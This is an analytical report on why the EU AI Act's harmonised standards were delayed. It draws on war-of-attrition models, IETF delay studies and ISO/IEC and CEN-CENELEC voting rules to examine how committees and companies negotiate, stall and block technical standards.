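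Damiano and colleagues studied deadlines more closely, in a model where each side's proposal is either good or bad and a coin toss decides the outcome if neither side has conceded by the deadline. Sides with good proposals never concede. Those with bad ones concede gradually at first, then stop as the deadline approaches. If they think the other's proposal is unlikely to be bad too, they are stalling and concede at the last moment, but if they think it likely, they are deadlocked and wait for the coin toss. The two cases look the same from outside until the deadline arrives. An extension hurts when the sides are stalling, because it postpones an agreement that would have come anyway, but helps when they are deadlocked, because it leaves more time for gradual concessions.

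### A worked example

Suppose quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, v = 1 and r is 10 per cent a year. These illustrative numbers do not describe any real committee. The mean quality μ is 1/2 and K(q) is (1 − q²)/2, so a company concedes after −10 × log(1 − q²) years. That is about 11 months for a proposal of quality 0.3, 2.9 years for one of 0.5, and 10.2 years for one of 0.8.

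The contest ends when the company with the worse proposal concedes, and it does worst when both proposals are good. If the qualities are 0.3 and 0.8, the committee adopts the better proposal after 11 months. Discounted to the start, the standard is worth 0.73, compared with an average of 0.55 from an immediate coin toss. If the qualities are 0.8 and 0.9, the committee waits 10.2 years to gain 0.1 in quality, and the standard's discounted value is 0.32, compared with 0.85 from an immediate coin toss.

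Averaged over all possible pairs, the wait is 10 × (3 − 4 log 2), or about 2.3 years. G(q) is (1 + q)/2, which stops exceeding (1 + v)q at q* = 1/(1 + 2v), or 1/3 when v = 1. A company of that quality concedes after about 1.2 years, so that is the best time for the neutral party to intervene by tossing the coin.

In the table, "value" means the expected quality of the adopted standard, discounted to the start. Picking the better proposal with no delay would give a value of 0.67.

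| | v = 1 | v = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait without intervention | 2.3 years | 0.57 years |
| Cut-off quality q* | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Best moment to intervene | 1.2 years | 1.5 years |
| Chance that the contest lasts that long | 44% | 11% |
| Average wait with intervention | 0.7 years | 0.45 years |
| Chance that the better proposal wins, with intervention | 78% | 94% |
| Value of an immediate coin toss | 0.50 | 0.50 |
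| Value of the contest without intervention | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Value with intervention at the best moment | 0.57 | 0.63 |

With v = 0.25, the winner gets only a quarter more than the loser. The contest then sorts the proposals so quickly that the neutral party should wait longer before intervening, and will seldom need to. Lowering v from 1 to 0.25 adds more value in this example (0.09) than the best-timed coin toss does at v = 1 (0.04). A committee may therefore gain more by reducing the companies' stakes, if it can, than by finding a good tie-breaker.

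### How well the model fits evaluation rules

Farrell and Simcoe wrote about compatibility standards, such as those that let one company's modem exchange data with another's. Any application of their model to AI tests is an inference from its assumptions, several of which fit those tests badly.

JTC 21 is much larger than the committee in the model. Nannini and colleagues count more than 1,000 contributing experts in five working groups. Most have no rival proposal, so the number of competing proposals matters more than the number of people. In an appendix, Farrell and Simcoe show that companies can follow the same concession formula when there are more than two proposals. The wait still grows, because it lasts until the sponsor of the second-best proposal concedes. In the example with v = 1, a third proposal would raise the average wait from 2.3 to 4.4 years.

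The contest also selects the better proposal only if each side knows something the other does not. If the quality of the two proposals always rises and falls together, each side can infer the other's quality from its own, and the contest causes delay without selecting the better one. This could easily happen with AI tests. Two groups that base their proposals on the same published research may know equally well how good both are, so neither learns anything from the other's persistence.

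The assumption of no compromise is less realistic. Even when setting compatibility standards, committees sometimes avoid choosing. Farrell and Simcoe mention a deadlock over the V.42 modem standard that ended when the committee included both protocols. An AI committee could likewise include both hiring tests, or rely on the words "where justified" in the Commission's request to leave the choice of metric to the provider.

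Strong vested interests may therefore produce a vague standard instead of a late one. If the text lets the provider of the hiring program choose between reporting average accuracy and the result for the worse-served group, the provider will choose the average because it is more likely to pass that way. The committee avoids a long argument by leaving the choice of measure to the provider. A quick agreement is weak evidence that the members agreed on how to test.

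Farrell and Simcoe note that when such options leave a standard incomplete, someone has to pay for converters between incompatible products. If users bear most of that cost but share the cost of delay with vendors, vendors will tend to leave too much open. By the same reasoning, companies may be too ready to accept a loose test if the people the system assesses bear most of the resulting errors.

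The possibility of compromise also weakens the case for a neutral decision-maker. *The Politics of Compromise* (Bonatti and Rantakari, 2013) models two sides that each choose how moderate a proposal to develop. If either can block the other, both have some reason to write something the other will accept. If an impartial party decides, both develop the version they like best, because the decision-maker can choose only among the proposals that exist. In the published version (Bonatti and Rantakari, 2016), always choosing the best finished proposal leads to excessive polarisation, and rules that favour later proposals do better. A tie-breaker that shortens one dispute over an AI test could therefore make the next pair of proposals more extreme.

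The model also leaves out differences in size. It treats the two sides as equal before they learn the quality of their proposals, so only quality affects how long they hold out. Farrell and Simcoe acknowledge that small firms often want a standard more than large ones do, in which case the contest may favour large firms' proposals. They cite an estimate that a medium to large company spends $50,000 a year on each standards body it joins, and they expect firms with strong vested interests to be over-represented as a result. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar imbalance at JTC 21 and attributes the limited involvement of academics and civil society largely to a lack of resources or awareness. A consumer group with one expert and a small travel budget may give up on a good test because it cannot afford another year of meetings.

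Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, found that when one side in a contest is expected to value victory more, the other side gives up quickly, even if it actually values victory more. In one of his numerical examples, the side that seems weaker has a 37 per cent chance of placing the higher value on winning but only a 15 per cent chance of winning. In the later version of the paper, Myatt (2025) adds that greater uncertainty about a side tends to make it stronger. If this carries over to AI standards, a large developer could get its preferred test without any visible fight, and no one could judge the test's quality from how quickly the committee agreed.

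Two equal sides need not follow Farrell and Simcoe's formula either. Farrell and Simcoe mention an alternative in which one side never concedes and the other gives up at once, which might have applied to IBM or AT&T when their industries looked to them for standards. *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information* (Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero, 2026) shows that a closely related contest has infinitely many equilibria (patterns of behaviour in which neither side gains by changing its plan alone), including the one that treats both sides equally.

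Theorists often select the equilibrium behind the formula by assuming a tiny chance that either side will never concede, as *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (2026) does. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero prove that this leaves a single equilibrium only if the value a side can place on winning has an upper limit. The formula therefore applies when the sides are alike and expect to be treated alike, which is a strong assumption for a committee that includes both multinational companies and trade unions.

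A deeper difficulty is that Farrell and Simcoe judge the contest by the sponsors' payoffs, which in their model rise with the quality of the standard. This is reasonable for modems, since a better protocol benefits both makers and users, but a better safety test may cost a company money by failing a product it wants to sell. Suppose a strict test catches nine out of ten harmful errors and a lenient one catches five, but the strict test forces every provider to redesign its system. The public would call the strict test better, while most providers would earn more under the lenient one. If the contest selects the proposal worth most to the participants, it may select the lenient test, which would be a success by Farrell and Simcoe's measure.

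Farrell and Simcoe assume that both sides prefer either proposal to no standard. *Brook no compromise* (Yao 2024) drops that assumption. In its model, two groups must agree on one of two reforms to replace a status quo, and a "hard" group prefers the status quo to its opponent's reform. If both groups are hard, they never adopt a reform. A group willing to compromise may also wait, to find out whether its opponent is hard. A hard group makes a final offer at its first opportunity, so an opponent's silence suggests that it is willing to compromise. In a war of attrition, however, silence suggests that the opponent is unwilling to compromise, so a long pause in a committee's work is hard to interpret.

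A company that dislikes both proposed tests may prefer to have no standard, and the AI Act's timetable has given such companies something to gain from delay. The EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026 partly to ensure that companies would have the standards they needed before the duties applied, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. *Regulating AI Agents* calls the late standards a key factor in the postponement. For a company that finds the duties expensive, delay was therefore a benefit in itself, whereas in Farrell and Simcoe's model it is always a loss. Such companies had an incentive to stall, but this does not show that any member of JTC 21 did so on purpose.

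The incentive also weakens as the new dates approach. Once the duties apply, providers with no cited standard or common specification to follow will need an outside assessment if they sell biometric systems, and otherwise will have to prove compliance themselves. Holding out then hurts them, as it does in the model, unless they expect the EU to postpone the duties again.

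## What has been measured about delay

The war-of-attrition model predicts longer delays when participants have more to gain from winning. Simcoe tested a similar prediction on a decade of internet standards and found that committees with more commercial participants took longer to agree. The evidence on the AI Act standards is thinner, consisting mostly of missed deadlines and explanations from people involved in the work.

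### Internet standards from 1993 to 2003

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the technical rules that let computers exchange data. Twenty-one people attended its first meeting in 1986, and by 2001 its meetings regularly drew more than 2,000, according to the chapter *Delay and de jure standardization* (2006). People from private companies made up about half of participants in 1993 and more than 80 per cent in 2001.

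The IETF works through groups that each take on one problem. Anyone can post a proposal, and the group debates it by email and at three meetings a year. The chair decides when the group has reached "rough consensus", which in practice means that well over half the active participants support the proposal. A steering group then reviews the text before publication.

Some IETF documents set standards, which tell developers what a product must do to be compatible. Others describe an experiment or give advice, and nobody has to comply with them. Both kinds go through the same review, often in the same group, so a slow chair or a difficult technology should delay both. Companies have much less reason to fight over the non-binding documents, so Simcoe used them to estimate how long standards would have taken without such fights.

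The data cover 2,601 proposals from 249 working groups, all submitted between January 1993 and December 2003 and revised at least once. Of these, 1,053 became standards, 553 became non-binding documents, and nearly all the rest expired. Standards took 774 days on average from first version to last, and non-binding documents took 595.

To measure commercial interest, Simcoe used what the paper calls the "suit-to-beard" ratio. This is the share of the organisations on a group's mailing list that had commercial internet addresses (.com or .net) in the year before a proposal arrived. A high share suggests that the technology is close to market, so that more companies have products at stake. In simplified form, the main estimate comes from this equation:

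days = a + b × share + c × standard + d × (share × standard) + other factors

Here "standard" is 1 for a standard and 0 for a non-binding document. The number b is the change in delay for non-binding documents when the commercial share rises by one percentage point, and d is the additional change for standards. The other factors include the year, the area of technology, the length of the draft and how busy the group was.

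Simcoe found that d was 7.8 days. The commercial share rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies 234 extra days, or nearly eight months, for a typical standard. The estimate varied with the method:

| Comparison | Extra days per percentage point |
|---|---|
| All published documents in the main sample | 7.8 |
| Only standards and non-binding documents with similar characteristics | 6.8 |
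| Only documents from the same working group | 5.4 |
| Allowing for proposals that changed from one kind to the other | 12.3 |

The last row addresses a possible bias, which is that authors who meet fierce opposition may turn a proposed standard into a non-binding document, and this would hide some of the conflict. Simcoe therefore used formal words such as "must" and "required" in the first version to predict which type of document its authors had intended. The resulting estimate is much less precise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1 to 24 days.

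The eight-month figure also depends on the assumption that, without conflict, standards would have sped up as much as non-binding documents did. As the commercial share rose, non-binding documents became faster by 3.3 days per percentage point, while standards became slower by only 4.5 days per point, or 135 days over the whole rise. When Simcoe looked at standards alone, the effect was 4.2 days per point, or about four months in total.

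The effect was largest for standards close to applications, where companies were introducing new products, and weaker for the older protocols underneath. This pattern fits an explanation based on commercial stakes. Standards with an academic or non-profit author also took about five months longer. Simcoe suggests that these authors have less to offer in a bargain, whereas a large company can license a patent or give way on another committee. But when Simcoe compared documents within the same group, the difference shrank to three months and was no longer statistically significant.

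Simcoe could not assign companies to working groups at random, so the subjects that attract companies may also be those where a binding text is unusually hard to write, a difficulty the non-binding documents would not reveal. The ratio measures who took part rather than what they stood to gain. A more direct measure of stakes, the patents held by organisations with proposals before a group, had no clear effect in the main comparison. The study is good evidence that commercial participation slowed the writing of standards, but weaker evidence that companies held out on purpose.

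Simcoe links the slowdown between 1993 and 2003 to distributional conflict, meaning disputes over who gains from a standard. These disputes probably explain only part of it. The average time for a standard grew by 49 days a year, but the time for non-binding documents, which nobody had much reason to fight over, also grew, by 31 days a year, or about three-fifths as much.

### How long European standards usually take

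At a European Parliament committee meeting in March 2026, participants raised concerns that a standard takes eight years on average. CEN and CENELEC replied in *Building Faster, Smarter European Standards for the Single Market* (2026) that the Commission's own evaluation puts the average at 6.1 years. CEN-CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe's Prosperity* (2026) breaks this down into 1.7 years for the Commission to prepare and adopt a request, three years or more for drafting, and 1.2 years for submission and citation.

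CEN and CENELEC also compared drafting times for harmonised standards and other European standards in 2024:

| Origin of the text | Harmonised | Not harmonised |
|---|---|---|
| European | 3.1 years | 2.6 years |
| Based on ISO or IEC work | 4.4 years | 2.7 years |

The average in the second row covers only ISO and IEC texts that became European standards, not everything the two organisations publish.

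CEN and CENELEC attribute the longer times for harmonised standards mainly to the Commission's checks. They have an interest in this explanation because it puts the responsibility on the Commission. Participants may also fight harder over harmonised standards because these carry a legal benefit. Simcoe could separate the effect of higher stakes from that of the procedure because both kinds of IETF document went through the same review. In Europe, harmonised standards have both higher stakes and more checks, so comparing their times with those of other standards can't separate the two effects.

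The gap is also much larger for texts based on ISO or IEC work (21 months) than for European ones (6 months). Higher stakes alone would probably lengthen both by similar amounts. The difference suggests that fitting an international text to EU law takes a lot of work, as JTC 21 found with ISO/IEC 42001.

The first AI request allowed 23 months, from May 2023 to April 2025, but a committee drafting European texts at the average pace would have needed until about June 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, on quality management, in July 2026. That was about 15 months after the original deadline but close to the average time for a harmonised standard.

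### How the AI Act standards fell behind

In April 2025, the month of the original deadline, CEN and CENELEC announced that the work would run into 2026. The revised deadline of 31 August 2025 also passed without a finished standard. In slides for a Council working party that September, JTC 21's secretariat projected the first standards for the third or fourth quarter of 2026.

In October 2025 the Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC set a new target of the fourth quarter of 2026 for the key standards and adopted measures to speed up the work. The Commission pressed for the "long-overdue standards" at JTC 21's plenary meeting in November, according to the European Trade Union Confederation in CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*. Within months, several standards were expected only by April 2027, after the new target, according to CADE's *Commission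 prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*.

| Date | Event | Delivery expected at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Commission issues its first request | April 2025 |
| September 2024 | CEN and CENELEC report significant delays | April 2025 still the formal deadline |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC announce that the work will slip | 2026 |
| June 2025 | Commission issues its revised request | 31 August 2025 in the request; August 2026 according to the secretariat |
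| September 2025 | Secretariat briefs the Council working party | First standards in the second half of 2026 |
| October 2025 | Boards adopt measures to speed up the work; first draft enters public enquiry | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
| January 2026 | Commission is preparing fallback guidance | April 2027 for several standards |
| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC publish EN 18286; EU postpones the high-risk duties | Other standards still to come |
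| October 2026 | Citation of EN 18286 takes effect | Other standards still to come |

The last stages of EN 18286, from public enquiry to adoption, took more than eight months. The 12-week enquiry began in October 2025. National members finished their formal vote on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue record *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and adoption followed a month later. At that pace, the drafts on risk management, logging and cybersecurity that entered enquiry in May 2026 would be ready in January or February 2027. They could be ready sooner if the committee skips the formal vote.

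By early December 2026, neither the accuracy draft nor the robustness draft had a recorded public enquiry. An enquiry takes 12 weeks, so a draft that had not entered one by then could not meet the target of the fourth quarter of 2026.

### Why the drafts were late

Most published explanations come from people or organisations involved in the process. JTC 21's secretariat told the Council working party that the standards were technically complex and the first of their kind, that consensus takes time, and that many of the experts were new to drafting. Smith, who takes part in standards work and chairs the AIQI Consortium, also mentions the standards bodies' limited resources. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house research service, points to disputes inside the committees. None accuses companies of holding out to protect their products, but people who have to keep working together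 would be unlikely to do so in public.

The Commission requested standards before the AI Act was final. When the Act appeared in the Official Journal in July 2024, 14 of the 23 months allowed for the work had already passed. The early request had its clearest effect on quality management, where JTC 21 wrote a new text because ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit the final Act. It explains less of the later delay. More than two years after the final Act appeared, the accuracy and robustness drafts were still unfinished, even though the revised request had kept the same ten subjects.

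The work also took longer because the subject was new. A focus on risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights is new to AI standards, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. The drafters could use standards for medical devices or machinery as a model for managing physical risks, but they had to work out for themselves how a company should assess other risks, such as a risk to equal treatment in hiring. Smith adds that the Commission requested standards in areas with no existing state of the art.

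The risk management standard has to deal directly with fundamental rights, yet it entered public enquiry in May 2026, ahead of accuracy and robustness. This suggests that fundamental rights are not the main difficulty. Engineers already had many metrics for accuracy and robustness, so the difficulty there may be choosing among methods more than lacking them. Delays in older industries also suggest that the novelty of AI is not the only cause. Smith mentions a revision of the European cement standard that had gone on for more than a decade.

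The committee's size is another common explanation for the delay. Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes a committee of hundreds of experts from 35 countries and calls it the largest and most inclusive that anyone in the field has seen. About 200 people registered for the November 2025 plenary, according to ETUC. More people submit more comments, and the newcomers have to learn the drafting rules.

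But a larger committee does not always decide more slowly, because its members often divide into a few coalitions, as Simcoe notes. *Learning When to Quit* (Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino, 2018), a later study of the IETF, found that a proposal's authors learned faster whether it would succeed when it drew more email discussion. The size of JTC 21 also does not easily explain why some of its drafts are more than a year ahead of others, unless its working groups differ in size or experience.

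Unpaid work could explain some of that difference. CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts, who draft the standards alongside their other jobs or on an employer's time. If only a few of them understand both the law and the technology, several drafts may have to wait for the same people. The Technical Boards seem to have noticed such a problem, because in October 2025 they asked for a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. This evidence is indirect, and a record of the hours spent on each draft would show whether the slow ones lacked labour or agreement.

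The best evidence of conflict comes from the Joint Research Centre, which reported that consensus on new work items and their scope was often difficult to reach, "testing the limits of decision-making processes in standardisation committees", and that this led to delays. The Centre is part of the Commission, which had reason to look for causes of delay outside its own timetable. But the Centre's remark is specific and matches Smith's account of heated debates over working methods, participation rules and governance.

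Companies can have a financial stake in such disputes. A company that already follows an international standard saves work if JTC 21 adopts it, and a company that sells testing services gains if the scope requires more tests. But members can also disagree about scope because they read the law differently. Smith describes the debates as a genuine tension between meeting the deadline and producing sound standards with broad support. Neither account identifies two groups with rival tests, each waiting for the other to give up.

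Farrell and Simcoe's war-of-attrition model is hard to apply to JTC 21 mainly because it leaves out compromise. JTC 21's members can redraft a clause, narrow its scope or move a subject into another standard, as they did when they divided the trustworthiness framework. Simcoe's model for the IETF study fits better. In it, participants can offer concessions, and the technology improves while they argue, so some delay is worthwhile. Delay becomes excessive only when winning brings private benefits and participants lose something by making concessions.

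The order in which the AI drafts advanced is consistent with that account. Companies probably have the most at stake in accuracy and robustness, and those drafts are among the last. But those drafts are also technically difficult, and having only about a dozen requested standards makes it hard to separate the two causes. The IETF effect is also too small to explain the whole delay, since even eight months of delay from commercial conflict would account for less than half of the 20 months between the original deadline and December 2026.

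A deadline much shorter than the usual drafting time and a late legal text probably explain most of the delay to EN 18286. Conflict of interest could plausibly explain why work on accuracy and robustness fell further behind, but the available evidence doesn't establish that it does.

### Whether the extra time improved the text

Delay does less harm if it produces a better standard. In earlier drafts of the IETF study, Simcoe found that standards that took longer received more citations, but found no such pattern among non-binding documents. Longer arguments may have led to better standards, or important standards may attract both more argument and more citations, whatever their quality.

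Ganglmair and colleagues looked at 16,000 IETF proposals, of which 24 per cent were published. Published proposals with more revisions later received more citations in patents. Early revisions changed the text more than later ones, so the gain from each additional round probably shrinks. Ganglmair and colleagues also estimate that 60 per cent of all the proposals were good enough to publish, but that their authors abandoned about two-thirds of these. If the same happens in JTC 21, a long process could lead a sponsor to abandon a useful test for lack of time.

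A standard can also take years and have little effect. *HTTP Cookies*, a participant's account of the IETF's standard for the small files that let websites recognise a browser, reports that the standard took five and a half years and the major vendors largely ignored it. The participant remembers a few people who seemed determined to delay or sabotage the work, including one who said their employer would never support the result. This is only one side's memory of the dispute, and the participant still thinks the discussions of privacy were valuable.

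Patent citations measure commercial influence, which is a poor guide to the quality of a safety test. A better measure would be whether the test catches harmful errors. Independent assessors could apply successive drafts of the accuracy standard to a single hiring program that is less accurate for one group of applicants than for another. The added time would have improved the standard if later drafts led more assessors to find and report the gap, but not if they only gave the provider more choice of metrics.

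To find out why a draft changed, researchers would need its full history and the log of comments, including who proposed each change and how the drafters responded. They could then see whether a threshold was removed because experts found a technical fault in it or because one group of members kept objecting. They could also see whether months were spent redrafting, waiting for the Commission's assessment or doing no work at all.

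Some JTC 21 projects fall outside the Commission's request, so a rough version of Simcoe's comparison is also possible there. If the requested standards took longer mainly where commercial participation was high, this would support the idea that conflict causes delay. Researchers would have to allow for the Commission's additional checks, and with so few projects, the margins of error would be wide.

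Simcoe could do the IETF study because the IETF archives its drafts and emails publicly. Outsiders can compare the enquiry draft of EN 18286 with the published text, but JTC 21's working drafts are confidential, so they cannot see what members conceded before October 2025. The European Ombudsman's request for more transparency may eventually open some of these records.

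## Who votes, and how many votes approve or block a standard

Only national standards bodies vote on drafts in SC 42 and JTC 21, so an expert who works on a draft and wants to stop it has to persuade enough of those bodies to oppose it. The number needed depends on the stage, on who else votes and, in Europe, on how large the countries are.

### The stages of an international standard

ISO and IEC have merged their procedures into a single set of rules, ISO/IEC (2026), which governs SC 42's ballots. Rossi (2026), in *Upcoming publication of a single aligned edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*, told ISO's committees that it would replace the separate supplements for ISO, IEC and JTC 1 on 5 October 2026.

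Each country has one vote. For each committee, a national body chooses whether to be a participating member, an observer or neither. Participating members must vote on all formal questions and contribute to meetings, while observers receive the documents and may comment and attend. A participating member that fails to vote on a proposal, an enquiry draft or a final draft gets a reminder, and becomes an observer if it does not respond satisfactorily within four weeks. Abstaining counts as taking part, so a country with no view can still keep its place.

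A working group of experts writes the first drafts by consensus, without voting. The experts a country appoints act in a personal capacity. The draft then goes to the committee, where national bodies have at least eight weeks to comment. The chair usually judges whether they agree instead of holding a vote.

The ballots that decide whether the text becomes a standard come later. National bodies have 12 weeks to vote on the enquiry draft and six weeks to vote on the final draft. Every national body may vote in both ballots, even if it has no part in the committee. A draft passes if it meets two conditions:

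- At least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour.
- No more than one-quarter of all the votes cast are negative.

An enquiry draft that passes and needs no technical changes goes straight to publication. If the committee makes technical changes, the countries vote again, either on a final draft or on a revised enquiry draft. If the enquiry draft fails, the committee can revise it for another vote, return it to the committee stage, publish it in a weaker form or cancel the project.

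The last column of the table assumes that 30 participating members vote, nobody abstains and no other country takes part.

| Ballot | Who votes | What approval requires | Negative votes that block |
|---|---|---|---|
| New proposal | Participating members | Two-thirds in favour, and enough countries to do the work | 11 |
| Committee draft | Usually nobody | Consensus as judged by the chair; two-thirds in favour may be enough in case of doubt | 11, if there is a vote |
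| Enquiry draft | All national bodies | Two-thirds of participating members in favour; at most one-quarter of all votes negative | 8 |
| Final draft | All national bodies | The same | 8 |
| Technical specification | Participating members | Two-thirds in favour | 11 |
| Technical report | Participating members | More than half in favour | 15 |

Eight, nine or ten opponents out of 30 can stop an International Standard but not a technical specification with the same content. A technical specification may contain requirements, but it does not have the status of an International Standard. SC 42 has chosen technical specifications for its series on testing AI, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). One part of the series covers red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. ISO and IEC also use technical specifications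 for subjects that are still developing, so the choice need not reflect opposition.

### How many negative votes block an international draft

If 30 countries vote, a draft can pass with up to seven negative votes. Eight would exceed the one-quarter limit of 7.5 and block the draft, even though 22 countries, or 73 per cent, support it. The two-thirds condition alone would allow ten negative votes, so only the one-quarter condition affects the result in this example.

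Votes from outside the committee can change the result in either direction. Suppose 20 other countries also vote, all in favour. The one-quarter condition then allows 12 negatives out of 50 votes, but 11 negatives from participating members are enough to block the draft, because 19 out of 30 is less than two-thirds. Now suppose all 30 participating members, the countries that worked on the draft, support it and 11 outsiders oppose it. The draft fails because 27 per cent of the 41 votes are negative.

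ISO and IEC leave abstentions out of the count, which makes blocking easier. If three of the 30 members abstain, 27 votes remain and seven negative votes are enough to block a standard. If seven abstain, six are enough. An abstention by a likely supporter therefore helps the opponents, although less than a negative vote would.

The count also excludes negative votes submitted without technical comments. Suppose 22 of the 30 members vote yes and eight vote no, but one of the eight gives no reasons. The negatives are then seven of 29 votes, or 24 per cent, and the draft passes. If a country sends comments that are not clearly technical, the committee's manager must contact it within two weeks. If the two disagree, the dispute goes to the technical management board, which supervises the committees.

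A country whose main objection is commercial must therefore find a technical one. If a strict accuracy test would cost its companies too much, it might object that the test gives different results in different laboratories. That may well be true, in which case the committee should improve the test. But requiring technical comments ensures only that a country gives a technical reason, which may not be why it voted no. The check is even weaker for new proposals, because a country must justify a no vote in writing but the secretariat is not allowed to judge whether the justification is valid.

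A minority of opponents can also end a project without any country voting against it, by keeping the draft in committee for long enough. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has been in the work programme for more than 30 months without reaching the enquiry stage, or more than 36 months without reaching the final approval stage. A committee can obtain one extension of up to 12 months.

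This is a firmer deadline than the ones the European Commission set for the AI Act standards. But unlike the coin toss in Farrell and Simcoe's model, cancellation leaves the committee with neither proposal, which suits a participant that prefers no standard. If several laboratories need to try out an evaluation method, the committee can put the project on hold, and that time does not count towards the limit.

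### Ballots on a European standard

A European standard goes through a public enquiry, a formal vote by the national members, and ratification, as CEN and CENELEC explain in an annex to the European Commission's reply to the European Ombudsman. The enquiry includes both a consultation and a ballot, and some of the AI standards can now be published on the strength of a positive ballot result alone.

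A 2022 amendment to the EU's standardisation law also restricts who makes the main decisions on standards that the Commission has requested. Only representatives of the national standards bodies may accept or refuse a request, accept the work items needed to fulfil it, and adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standards.

The amendment made the largest difference at ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications, where companies can be members and vote directly. National bodies already cast the votes in CEN and CENELEC, so for JTC 21 the law mainly prevents a later change that would give companies or anyone else a direct vote on the AI Act standards. It does not regulate how companies influence the national bodies.

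European ballots also differ from those of ISO and IEC because larger countries carry more weight. Suppose that a draft needs the support of countries with at least 65 per cent of the population of all those voting, the same share that EU governments need to pass most laws in the Council. Countries with more than 35 per cent of that population could then block the draft.

CEN and CENELEC have members in 34 countries, including the United Kingdom and Türkiye. The table uses rounded population figures and assumes that nobody abstains.

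| Countries that vote against | Share of population if only the 27 EU countries vote | Share if all 34 vote |
|---|---|---|
| Germany and France | 34% | 24% |
| Germany, France and Italy | 47% | 34% |
| Germany, France, Italy and Spain | 58% | 41% |

If only the EU countries vote, Germany and France fall just short of the 35 per cent needed to block a draft and need one more country, such as Austria. If all 34 countries vote, Germany, France and Italy together fall just short, but adding Spain is enough. If each country had one vote, four countries could not block a draft on which 30 had voted.

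The weighting of votes affects where a company should concentrate its efforts. In SC 42, a small country's vote counts as much as Germany's, and its national committee may have only a few active AI experts, so a company could gain a vote by sending one well-prepared person to that committee. In a population-weighted ballot, a company gains more by being active in a few large countries, where it will probably meet more competitors and opponents.

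### How a possible negative vote changes the wording

Under ISO and IEC rules, a country that finds a draft unacceptable must vote no and give its reasons. It cannot make a yes vote conditional on changes. The committee must respond to every comment and make every attempt to resolve negative votes.

By the final ballot, the committee can no longer make technical changes, and it keeps any comments for the next revision of the standard. A country that wants different wording therefore has to object earlier, while the working group can still change the text. ISO and IEC also ask countries to raise objections early, so that disputes don't begin at the end of a project.

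Suppose a draft in SC 42 requires hiring programs to have an error rate below 5 per cent. Of 30 countries, 20 support the threshold and ten oppose it. The draft would fail, since eight negative votes are enough to block it. Its supporters would need to persuade only three of the ten opponents to change their votes, which would leave seven against.

The drafters will therefore look for the three countries that are easiest to persuade. Perhaps these would accept the threshold if providers could choose their own test data. That small concession could make the requirement much easier to meet, because a provider could test its program on job applicants whom it ranks well. The published text would still set the threshold at 5 per cent, and 23 countries would have voted in favour.

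Countries that want strict tests can use the same threat. If eight of the 20 supporters would vote against a text without a threshold, they can block a vague standard. A text must be acceptable to 23 of the 30 countries to pass, and these may include some from both camps. A process requirement is an obvious compromise because it makes testing a duty, as one camp wants, without setting the fixed pass mark that the other opposes.

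The effect of a threat to vote no also depends on what the country making it would lose if there were no standard. A country whose companies would rather have no standard loses little by voting no. A country that wants strict tests may hesitate, because without a standard each provider would argue for its own test. But it may also prefer no standard to a weak one that, once cited, would give providers a presumption of conformity.

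Such threats leave few public traces. A country can get wording changed by saying in a meeting that it would otherwise vote no, and the later ballot then records a yes, so even a large majority may follow a long negotiation. The ETUC newsletter partly describes the stage at which this bargaining happens. In November 2025, six months before the risk management draft went to enquiry, the working group had dealt with requests to reconsider the draft's definitions and its clause on the risk management system, and was still going through requests about the risk management process. The newsletter does not mention any threat of a negative vote, and the requests may simply have corrected mistakes.

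### How EN 18286 passed its ballots

ETUC reports that the experts in JTC 21's Working Group 2 unanimously agreed on the text of the quality management standard on 14 October 2025. Their agreement did not bind the national members, which voted and commented on the text during the public enquiry from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026.

The formal vote on EN 18286 ended on 11 June, 20 weeks after the enquiry closed, and CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard in July. This vote, which can be skipped, let the countries decide on the text as revised after the enquiry.

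EN 18286 is a poor guide to how the remaining drafts will fare, because it sets no pass mark that would keep a product off the market. A country can support a documented test procedure without agreeing on how accurate a hiring program should be. The accuracy and robustness drafts will better show whether countries use their votes to block or weaken an evaluation.

### Who decides how a country votes

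A country's position usually comes from a national committee, often called a mirror committee because it follows the work of the corresponding international or European committee. Companies, consultants, researchers and public authorities sit on these committees, along with a few consumer groups, trade unions and other civil-society organisations. ISO and IEC require each national body to take account of all relevant interests in its country, but let it decide how. They encourage a national body to abstain if its experts disagree or if it has no experts on the subject.

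A small share of the people involved can therefore block a draft. Suppose 30 countries each have a national committee of ten people that decides by majority. Six people in each of eight countries, or 48 of the 300 people (16 per cent), can then produce the eight negative votes needed in SC 42. If the national committees work by consensus instead, a minority may be unable to obtain a negative vote but could still cause an abstention. Three abstentions reduce the negative votes needed from eight to seven.

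International companies have an advantage in this system. A company with offices in ten countries can try to place an employee on each country's committee and argue for the same wording in all ten, while a national charity can usually join only one. The votes may then look like ten separate national judgments even though the same company argued for them. They may also reflect real agreement, since a good technical argument should persuade people in more than one country.

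Outsiders can seldom tell whether eight countries objected to a test for separate reasons or because of one company. According to the European Commission, JTC 21's internal platform lists only the national standards body that appointed each expert, not the expert's employer. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct also tells participants not to reveal who said something in a meeting, or whom that person works for, unless it appears in the official minutes or the person agrees. This confidentiality makes objections harder to trace, but it may also help experts speak more freely than their employers would like.

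Researchers had criticised this arrangement before the AI Act became law. In *Inclusive AI governance*, a discussion paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna (2023) found that EU policymakers appeared to rely on standards for detailed guidance on protecting fundamental rights, but that standards bodies seemed to lack the expertise and legitimacy for such decisions. Giving each country one vote does not remove that problem, because a national committee dominated by engineers from industry may not include anyone who knows discrimination law.

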